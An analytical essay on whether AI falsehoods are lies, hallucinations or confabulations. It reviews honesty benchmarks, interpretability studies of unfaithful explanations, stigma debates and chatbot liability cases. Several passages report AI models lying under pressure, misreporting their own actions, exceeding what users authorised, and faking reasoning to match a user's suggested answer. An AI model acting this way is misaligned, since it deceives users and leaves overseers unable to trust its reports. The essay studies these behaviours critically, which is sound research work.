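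Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest of the ten main results. No model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. When the models neither lied nor were plainly honest, they evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts were written to provoke lies, so the figures do not measure how often a current chatbot lies to an ordinary user.

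They do show that a model can make a false statement even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. Some of the prompts test for behavior close to the fabrications that users complain about. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which used MASK to test a way of making models more honest by adjusting their internal activity, lists six kinds of pressure. One tests whether a model will invent or manipulate statistics, which can look no more deceptive to a reader than an invented reference, and another tests whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already produced.

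### How far the test supports the word "lie"

The scoring depends on another model's reading of the replies. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also compared the verdicts with what GPT-4o reported about its own statements when taken out of its role, and the two matched in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive replies. But an admission from GPT-4o does not show that it was aware of lying at the time, because it could have compared the earlier statement with the facts and noticed that they differed, as it could with a statement written by someone else.

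Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the second result could come from the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief isn't counted as lying, and larger models are more consistent. Suppose that two models each contradict half of their beliefs. If the smaller one has a consistent belief in 60% of the examples and the larger one in 90%, their lie rates will be 30% and 45%, though neither is more honest. Ren and colleagues also calculate lie rates using only the examples in which a model has a consistent belief, which avoids this problem.

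Adding an instruction to be "honest and truthful" raised the honesty score by 12.2% for one small Llama 2 model and 8.8% for another. Training the models so that their internal activity was more like their activity under instructions to be honest raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. The added instruction contained no new facts, so at least some of the models' false statements under pressure were not due to ignorance.

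Intent is the weakest part of the test. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they build the intent to mislead into the prompts and do not check for it in the model. In some examples the model makes a false statement directly to a user. In others it drafts something that a user could use to deceive other people, where the obvious intent is the user's. A speechwriter who knowingly puts a false figure in a minister's speech has done something wrong, but we might hesitate to say that the speechwriter lied.

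A model is not necessarily lying when its statement contradicts its belief. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro often explained invented terms that it would have said did not exist if asked directly. By the comparison in MASK, many of those explanations would contradict what the model "believed". Yet nobody had given it a reason to mislead, and it is at least as likely that the form of the question led it to skip checking whether the term existed as that it meant to deceive. "Lie" seems the wrong word for that, and "confabulation" a fairly good one. Before calling the explanations lies, we would want to see that they were more frequent when a false answer served some goal than when it didn't.

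The purpose may, however, come from training rather than the prompt. One explanation for fake citations is that raters reward them. If so, a model might learn to produce them even when it has information that they are false, and a test that varies only the prompt would not detect this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the model's release in September 2026 after internal testing. The model was due in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

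Deception was only part of the reason, as the model also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the inaccuracies were about both actions it had taken and actions it had not.

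None of these accounts explains how OpenAI decided that the behaviour was deceptive rather than merely inaccurate. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program, skips the tests and reports that they passed. The false report could have several explanations.

- It may have lost track of a long series of steps and filled in the usual ending, since reports of a repair generally say that the tests passed. That would be close to confabulation.
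- It may have run the wrong tests and misread the result, which would be an ordinary error.
- It may have learned in training that reports of success earn higher rewards, and have written one despite having the information that it skipped the tests. Whether or not a model can intend anything, that is much closer to a lie.

The report is equally false and misleading in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better record-keeping might help a model that lost track of what it had done, but it would do little about one that has learned to report success whether or not it succeeded. According to Engadget, Jain said OpenAI would investigate the root cause, use training that rewards the correct behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The plan to investigate suggests that OpenAI did not yet know why the model behaved as it did.

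A model's report on its own actions also differs from a reference it produces from memory. The record of what it did may be in the prompt or in a log, where the developer can compare it with the report. Missing knowledge excuses a wrong birthday, but the model may have the knowledge it needs to report its actions correctly. Asking the model why it misreported them would be of limited use, because its account of its reasoning can also be false.

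### Whether "confabulation" clears the model in advance

When a neurologist diagnoses confabulation, part of the diagnosis is that the patient isn't trying to deceive anyone. The neurologist knows the patient's history, has seen how he reacts when people contradict him, and may have noticed that he acts on the story. Someone who calls a chatbot's false answer a confabulation has usually seen only the answer. Edwards describes confabulation as filling a gap "without intending to deceive others", but nobody has checked whether that is true of the chatbot.

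Writers can avoid the assumption by defining the word without mentioning intent, as Kim and colleagues do. Their label would apply both to a model that lacked the fact and to one that was hiding it. Farquhar and colleagues' definition is harder to apply because it excludes lies, and a model that made up a different lie each time would also have high semantic entropy. Readers of either paper may still assume the ordinary meaning when they read that a model "confabulated".

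ChatGPT had no evident reason to mislead Smerdon about the most cited paper in economics, since a real title would have pleased him just as well. "Confabulated" is a reasonable guess there, although it is doubtful on any of the three views of model belief that ChatGPT believed its answer. The guess is much less safe when a false statement makes the model's own work look better than it was. A developer who calls such a statement a confabulation before comparing it with the log has ruled out deceit without checking the evidence.

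## False accounts a model gives of its own reasoning

If a model says it ran tests that it skipped, a developer can check the log. A model's account of how it arrived at an answer is harder to check, because an ordinary log does not record that. Psychologists also use "confabulation" for false accounts of this kind in people. In this broader sense, the word means a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. People without amnesia or brain damage give such explanations too.

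### Sincere but false explanations in people

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking passers-by which was the best and why. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of people, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody gave the position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

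In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they infer a plausible reason from common ideas about why people do things. In some of their evidence, outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. If the participants had been observing the real causes, their explanations should have been more accurate than the outsiders'.

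Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the stocking experiment held shoppers to an unfair standard. The effect of position can be seen only by comparing many shoppers, which a single shopper cannot do. The experiment therefore shows that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but not that they usually are.

The cause is clearer in research on split-brain patients. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., a patient whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. The snowy scene had not reached his speaking hemisphere, but when they asked about the shovel,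 P.S. said without hesitation that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes sense of whatever the person has just done.

Few people have had this operation, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a similar result in 120 people who had not. They showed each person pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most about a quarter when later reports of suspicion are included. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. This is known as choice blindness. The explanations for swapped and genuine choices were much alike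 in confidence and detail, so how an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The clearest parallel in a language model comes from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which Lindsey and colleagues found the refusal circuit. They asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens.

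The researchers found a different method inside the model, with two calculations running in parallel.

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers. Together they activate a feature for a sum somewhere near 92.
2. Other features respond to the last digits. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and indicates that the sum ends in 5.
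3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither calculation involves carrying a 1. Claude's explanation is right that 6 and 9 mattered, but otherwise it describes the method children learn at school.

To trace this, the researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The replacement model was trained to reproduce Claude's internal calculations using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers worked backwards from the answer to see which features had strengthened which others, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. They treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model by suppressing or swapping features.

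When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers that end in 9. They also suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. By the same logic, Claude should then have answered 92, but it answered 91. So the last-digit features affect the answer, but the account of how they do so is incomplete.

The same feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when Claude was completing the year in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could work out by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. A model can therefore calculate part of a reference, but if a reader asked where the year came from, it would probably not mention the addition.

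The method has large gaps. The replacement model copies Claude imperfectly, and researchers choose the labels for its features. Attribution graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, though these determine how information moves from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published a way to explain some of these patterns four months later. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. They cannot rule out that Claude also carries digits in a way the graph misses. But when they traced the 95 in the conversation where Claude explained itself, they found the same two calculations, so its explanation at least leaves out most of what they found.

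"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Claude's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its actual method because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and it learned to write similar ones. Its method of adding developed because it gave right answers. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match the method.

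Claude said "I added", which is a claim about what it did, even if, on a more charitable reading, it took "how did you get that?" as a request to show that 95 is correct. Its reply does show that. A person who remembers that 12 times 12 is 144 might also answer by multiplying it out, without meaning to claim that they had found the answer that way.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a "chain of thought", and the answer depends partly on that text. The written reasoning should therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer, but it can still be misleading.

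Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. In one version it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph of its computation showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4, divided by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, its working reflected a real calculation, and it gave the root as 8 whatever the user suggested.

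The researchers call the first case "bullshitting" in Frankfurt's sense and the second "motivated reasoning", though they also write that the model worked backwards to "confabulate" the value. The second case more closely matches the stocking experiment. The user's suggestion determined the answer, just as position influenced the shoppers, but the working presents the answer as the result of something else.

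These are single examples from one model. To measure how often written reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers use hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular option. The researchers keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. A second language model judges whether the hint is mentioned, as in earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025), because keyword searches can be misleading.

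*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 12 reasoning models, including openly available or low-cost ones such as OLMo and Seed-1.6-Flash. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases the hint influenced (69.7%) and gave no explicit sign of it in the rest. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The exact rates depend heavily on the scoring method. A second, two-stage method gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the ranking of two models from the same family.

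| Share of cases in which the hint was acknowledged | Larger model (OLMo-3.1-32B-Think) | Smaller model (OLMo-3-7B-Think) |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | 81.0% | 56.9% |
| Two-stage method | 71.9% | 80.2% |

One would conclude from the first method that the larger model is much more open about hints, and from the second that the smaller one is.

Counting switches can also make a model look less open than it is, because some switches are coincidences. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 80 questions and the model mentions the hint every time. If the model also moves to the hinted option on another 20 questions because its answers vary between runs, its score will be 80%, even though it disclosed every real influence. To correct for this, researchers need to know how often the model makes the same switch without a hint.

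*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the broader objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to an option, which the model then supports with reasons that do affect its final answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but not invented. An omission is therefore weaker evidence of confabulation than the made-up cosine. A model that had learned to conceal the hint would also omit it, but that would be closer to lying.

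### Self-reports that are partly accurate

Models' reports about themselves are not always invented. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who led the addition study, tested whether Claude models could notice a change he had made to their internal activity. He recorded a model's activity $h_w$ just before it replied to "Tell me about" a certain word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activity $\bar{h}$ for other words. The difference represents the concept. He then added it, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activity in a different conversation:

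$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_w - \bar{h})$$

In that conversation he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because the model might otherwise have inferred the injection from repeated mentions of bread in its own output.

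Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

Even the successful replies may be partly invented. When Lindsey injected the concept of text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected it with loudness or shouting, but also described it as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and roughly what it was. He thinks the rest may be embellishment encouraged by the prompt.

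The prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. A user who asks a chatbot this kind of open question is therefore much more likely to get an unsupported "yes" than an accurate report.

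In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test on large open models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably identify what it was. In those cases, they tended to name common, concrete things, such as an apple. Lederman and Mahowald call these answers confabulations. The word fits well because the model has some real information about its state and invents the rest, much as patients build false accounts around real memories.

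The ability to detect injected concepts seems to depend on later training. The base models Lindsey tested often claimed to detect injections that had not occurred, and none did better than chance overall. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest, with no false alarms, when a trained model was acting as an assistant. Researchers can also train the ability directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly named one, "volcano", that had not appeared in its training for the task. False self-reports are therefore not inherent to language models, at least for something as simple as a single injected concept.

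### A planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model to say the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but he wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply. Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason it had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on a trace of what it had been about to say, and Lindsey had altered that trace.

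Johansson and Hall swapped the photograph but did not alter the participant's brain. The closer equivalent is the first version of Lindsey's experiment, in which he planted only the word, and the models usually noticed. That does not make Claude better than people at noticing a swap, because a random word is much easier to spot than a similar face. The second version is more like giving someone a false memory of an intention and then asking for the reasons behind it. Perhaps nobody could be expected to do more than invent a reason under those conditions.

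### Whether a model is confabulating or reciting

Calling any of these cases a "hallucination" gives little information about it. Under a broad definition, any false output is a hallucination, including Claude's account of carrying the 1. The arithmetic in that account is correct, since 6 plus 9 is 15 and 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. The only false part is the claim that Claude got the answer this way, which someone checking the reply for factual errors would miss. "Confabulation", in the psychological sense, describes exactly this mistake.

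One objection to calling this confabulation is that Claude may just be repeating how people explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people do something similar when they explain themselves with common ideas about human behaviour, so a borrowed explanation can still be confabulation. But the shoppers and P.S. made their explanations fit what they had just done. P.S. had to explain choosing a shovel, for which there was no standard explanation. Claude had correctly answered an ordinary sum, and the textbook explanation fits that answer whether or not Claude has any information about its own method.

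Asking Claude to explain an unusual answer would be more informative. Researchers could suppress the features for a number ending in 6, so that Claude answers 98, then restore them and ask how it got 98. Claude could reply in at least three ways.

| Claude's explanation of 98 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The usual steps with the 1 carried, which lead to 95 | It is reciting a standard explanation |
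| Invented steps that lead to 98 | It is making up an explanation to fit its answer, as P.S. did |
| A report that something interfered with the last digit | It has some information about its own processing |

One reply would not be enough, since a model might apologise and correct the sum, which would show only that it had checked the arithmetic. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many sums and alterations, and see whether the explanations changed with them. Claude's invented reason for "bread" is some evidence that it can do what P.S. did, because the reply was odd and had no textbook explanation.

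Researchers could also adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders by showing a second model the sum and the answer and asking how the first model probably got it. If the second model gives the same explanation, the first model's explanation is not evidence that it has special knowledge of itself. The psychological definition also requires sincerity, which none of these tests would establish.

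Even a correct explanation does not show that a model examined its own reasoning. Lindsey points out that a model may accurately describe itself as a "transformer-based language model" only because it learned to say so in training. Accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 have been online since March 2025, and newer models may well have trained on them. If one of those models says that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, it could be describing its method correctly but only repeating what it learned from those accounts.

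## Effects of the labels on patients and on who is held responsible

A label can describe a model's errors well and still harm people. Some psychiatrists think "hallucination" adds to the stigma of mental illness. Other critics think it draws blame away from the companies that build and sell language models. Research on how models work cannot settle either claim, because both are about how people react to a word.

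### The stigma objection

Søren Østergaard, a psychiatrist, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs the Center for Humanities Computing at Aarhus University, objected to the word "hallucination" in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in May 2023. According to the center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they consider it imprecise and potentially stigmatising. They suggested more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" (a conclusion that does not follow) and "hasty generalization". These labels suit mistakes in reasoning, but they don't fit the North and Thomas reference, which is not a conclusion from anything. Annette Gerstenberg of the University of Potsdam traced the history of "hallucination" and, according to the university's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025), also found the term "misleading and potentially stigmatizing".

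*A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023) calls the term stigmatising, without the qualifier "potentially", both to people who hallucinate and to AI systems. The claim about AI systems is hard to take seriously, because some distrust of a chatbot that invents references is justified, whereas a patient can lose a job because of a bad reputation.

They do not explain how the word would harm patients, but it could do so in at least two ways. People may learn from the news that hallucinating means stating falsehoods with complete confidence. They might then be slower to believe someone with schizophrenia about a theft or a drug's side effects, although a person who hears voices can be a good witness to both. The word may also become a joke. Google's search AI once recommended glue to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, and someone whose voices threaten him may dislike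 hearing the same word used for that mistake.

If the word does have such effects, they matter. *When AI Meets Schizophrenia* (2026), an article from the AI division of the Psychological Society of South Africa, describes stigma as one of the biggest barriers to seeking help and adds that people wait years, on average, between their first symptoms and the right diagnosis. Stigma also silences people who have no mental illness. People who lose their sight often see patterns or figures that are not there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome, and many tell nobody for fear of seeming mad.

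It is hard to say how much chatbots add to this, because people told each other "you must be hallucinating" long before ChatGPT. The word is also older than its psychiatric meaning. The Latin *alucinari* meant to wander in the mind or to talk idly, and the French psychiatrist Esquirol gave "hallucination" its modern clinical sense only in the early nineteenth century.

The best evidence on stigma would come from people who hallucinate, but Hatem and colleagues cite no data on them. Professionals wrote the PsySSA article, with Claude as an editor, and they do not ask anyone to stop using the word "hallucination". They use the shared term to correct myths about schizophrenia, such as the idea that it means having a split personality. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, one participant explains that AI "produces what's called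 hallucinations" and does not object to the term. But the interviews were about therapy, and obsessive-compulsive disorder is not a psychotic illness, so this is weak evidence about stigma.

Some evidence suggests that names affect how patients are treated. In 2002, after a request from patients' families, Japanese psychiatrists replaced a name for schizophrenia that meant roughly "split-mind disease". Over the next three years, the share of cases in which doctors told patients their diagnosis rose from about 37% to about 70%. A borrowed word in an article about chatbots probably has a much weaker effect, because the Japanese term was the name of the illness itself and doctors had to say it directly to patients.

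### Thornton's proposal and Brender's reply

Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, at first recommended "confabulation". After Teva Brender, an internist in San Francisco, used "hallucination" in an article on chatbots in medicine, Thornton and his colleagues responded with a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023. AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, quotes both the letter and Brender's reply.

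Thornton argued that "confabulation" matched clinical usage and would avoid further stigma. His example was the citing of nonexistent references. Brender agreed that doctors should abandon "hallucination", but he also objected to "confabulation" because its definition mentions intention, if only to rule it out, and intention implies goals and aims. He concluded that the word arguably treats AI as if it were alive and raises "the troublesome question of sentience".

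Saying that a chatbot has no intention of deceiving anyone does not logically imply that it has aims, since we can say the same of a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Brender has a better case about how such remarks sound. Nobody would bother to say that a thermometer didn't mean to deceive, so saying it of a chatbot suggests that the chatbot could have meant to.

Hatem and colleagues thanked Brender and changed their recommendation to "AI misinformation". That term does not refer to patients, but it is less precise than the one they gave up. People use "misinformation" for any false information that circulates, so it covers both an invented citation and a myth that a model has copied from the web.

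They also asked ChatGPT for an accurate word and quoted its answer, "misinformation". Østergaard and Nielbo had also asked GPT-3.5 for alternatives. This was an odd choice, since both papers are about how unreliable such answers can be.

### Whether "confabulation" moves the burden to other patients

Thornton's first proposal would spare people who hallucinate, but confabulation is a symptom too. De Boer and colleagues associate it mostly with dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome. They apply the word to language models without discussing stigma. If borrowing "hallucination" harms people with psychosis, the same reasoning implies that borrowing "confabulation" harms people with dementia or brain injuries. People with Korsakoff's syndrome already face prejudice about drinking.

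For now the risk is probably smaller, because fewer people know the word "confabulation". Smith and colleagues counted its unfamiliarity as a disadvantage, but it also gives patients some protection, which would fade if the word became the usual term for chatbot errors. A doctor might then tell a woman that her father is confabulating when she knows the word only from articles about ChatGPT. She may be relieved that he isn't lying to her. She may also conclude that she can't trust anything he says, although many confabulating patients are reliable about most things.

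Patients who confabulate tend not to recognise that they do it and may not know that the word applies to them, so a lack of complaints from them would not show that the label is harmless. People who hallucinate can often say what they think of the word "hallucination", but to study the effects of "confabulation", researchers would have to ask relatives and carers as well.

A comparison can also stigmatise without using either word. The psychiatrist Robin Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, rejects the term "hallucination" but does not mention stigma. ChatGPT had given him five references on the thalamus, a brain structure, and he could not trace three of them. He twice asked it to correct a wrong reference, and each time it apologised and supplied another wrong one.

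Emsley ends by saying that he would no more recommend ChatGPT than a colleague with *pseudologia fantastica*, or compulsive lying. He is joking, but he still gives a psychiatric condition as a reason not to work with someone. Chatbot users who talk about hallucinations, by contrast, are not judging people who hear voices.

### The charge that "hallucination" deflects blame

Emsley complains that people who speak of hallucinations are being charitable. He prefers "fabrication" and "falsification", which he takes from the US government's definition of research misconduct, and accepts "confabulation" only if one assumes no malicious intent.

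In the United Nations University article, Marwala similarly writes that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by shifting blame to a machine that feels nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the usage appalling because it presents plain errors as quirks of the system. Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to make their models seem human and to deflect responsibility for false output.

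The argument depends on a difference between patients and products. Nobody designs a patient's hallucination, but ChatGPT produced the North and Thomas reference after people had chosen how to train the model, whether to reward guesses, whether it should search for sources and when to release it. "ChatGPT hallucinated a paper" leaves out these decisions and may give the impression that the error was bad luck.

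In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that "hallucination" encourages misconceptions about how a model works, and that "confabulation" would be better if we wanted a psychiatric term. They write in The Wire Science that a chatbot that gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion is not malfunctioning, because its makers designed it to produce plausible replies and to guess when its data run out.

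This is partly right, but "by design" makes the errors sound more deliberate than they are. Developers also train models to decline questions, and they would presumably prefer a chatbot that never made up a population for Mars. Makers can still be responsible for results they don't want. If a car's brakes fail, we call it a malfunction, and that is a reason to blame the manufacturer. The trouble with "hallucination" is that it describes a kind of fault for which we don't usually look for a manufacturer.

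"Confabulation" has the same weakness, arguably to a greater degree, because the clinical term implies that the patient is not to blame. When a writer applies it to a chatbot, readers may excuse the company too, even though a model's lack of intentions is not evidence of what its developers knew or how careful they were. A company could knowingly release a chatbot that invents refund policies, and each invention might still be a confabulation.

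Plain words can also shift blame to the machine. In April 2025 a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, wrongly told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, calling this "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He corrected the mistake openly and used no psychiatric term, but his sentence still makes the bot the source of the error, whereas "We gave you wrong information" would have made it the company's. The choice between the chatbot and the company as the subject of the sentence may matter more than the choice of verb, though "The chatbot lied" puts even more blame on the machine.

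### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A small case in Canada tested whether a company can avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt paid the full fare to Toronto and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, as Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* recounts. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

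Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove five things.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company dealing with a customer |
| The information was false or misleading | It was |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
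| Moffatt reasonably relied on the information | A customer has no reason to trust one part of a website less than another |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt lost C$650.88 |

In *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, a note for the law firm Dentons, Thompson (2024) explains that the loss was essentially the difference between the bereavement fare and the price Moffatt had paid. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

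The airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its first defence was that the chatbot's message had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal did not accept that customers should have to check one page of a company's website against another. Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

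None of the five requirements concerns the chatbot's internal state. Moffatt did not need to show that the chatbot had perceived, remembered or intended anything, and proving that it had confabulated would not have helped Air Canada.

Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. An employee could have typed the false sentence into a script. PYMNTS nevertheless treats the case as an example of a system filling a gap in its knowledge.

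The decision also carries limited weight. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. PYMNTS goes much further and concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company "owns what its model said". But it discusses only one ruling, *Moffatt*, since the Cursor incident ended in a correction on Reddit.

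### Later rulings on fault

A defamation case in the US state of Georgia ended differently. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights organisation's lawsuit against a state attorney general. According to the summary, the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the organisation, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company, partly because Walters had not shown that it was negligent or acted with "actual malice".

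In American law, actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. This test concerns state of mind, and the court applied it to OpenAI rather than to ChatGPT. OpenAI could know that its system sometimes makes mistakes without knowing that a particular sentence about Walters was false.

OpenAI's warnings helped its defence. The journalist had seen notices that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he soon found out that the summary was false. This gives the critics' charge some support, though it comes from the warnings and not from the word "hallucination". If a company persuades everyone that false output is a familiar weakness of chatbots, it can argue that a sensible reader would not have believed it. Air Canada could not easily have made that argument about its own refund policy, because the airline is the best source a customer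 has on it.

In another case, the judge used the word "hallucination" without excusing the people involved. Music publishers had sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, and the company's lawyers used Claude to format citations in an expert's statement. For one real article, Claude supplied a false title and the wrong authors. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called this an AI hallucination in a May 2025 ruling. She was more concerned that the lawyers had missed the error even though they said they had checked the citations by hand. She struck the affected paragraph from the statement.

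Financial regulators in the United States also use the word while treating errors as someone's responsibility. PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists hallucinations as a compliance risk in its 2026 report and defines them as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Lloyd's of London has sold insurance against losses from hallucinations since May 2025, which suggests that firms buying it expect they could be held liable.

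A metaphor may have little effect on judges and regulators, because they follow rules about who owes a duty to whom. It could still deflect blame in the minds of ordinary readers, who have no such rules.

### Testing the effect on readers

The closest experiment comes from research on art. In 2020 Ziv Epstein and colleagues told people about a picture made with AI, describing the system to some as a tool and to others as an agent. People who read the "agent" version assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system. So language that makes AI seem human can change how people assign responsibility, though not necessarily in the developer's favour. It is uncertain whether the same would hold for a harmful error, or for two words as similar as "hallucinated" and "confabulated".

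Researchers could test this directly with the *Moffatt* story. Three groups would read the same account of the refund, except that the chatbot "hallucinated", "confabulated" or "made up" the policy. A fourth group would read that the airline gave false information. Everyone would then say how much they blamed the airline, the developer and the chatbot, and whether they would trust the chatbot again. Without the fourth group, the researchers might attribute to the verb an effect that comes from making the chatbot the subject of the sentence.

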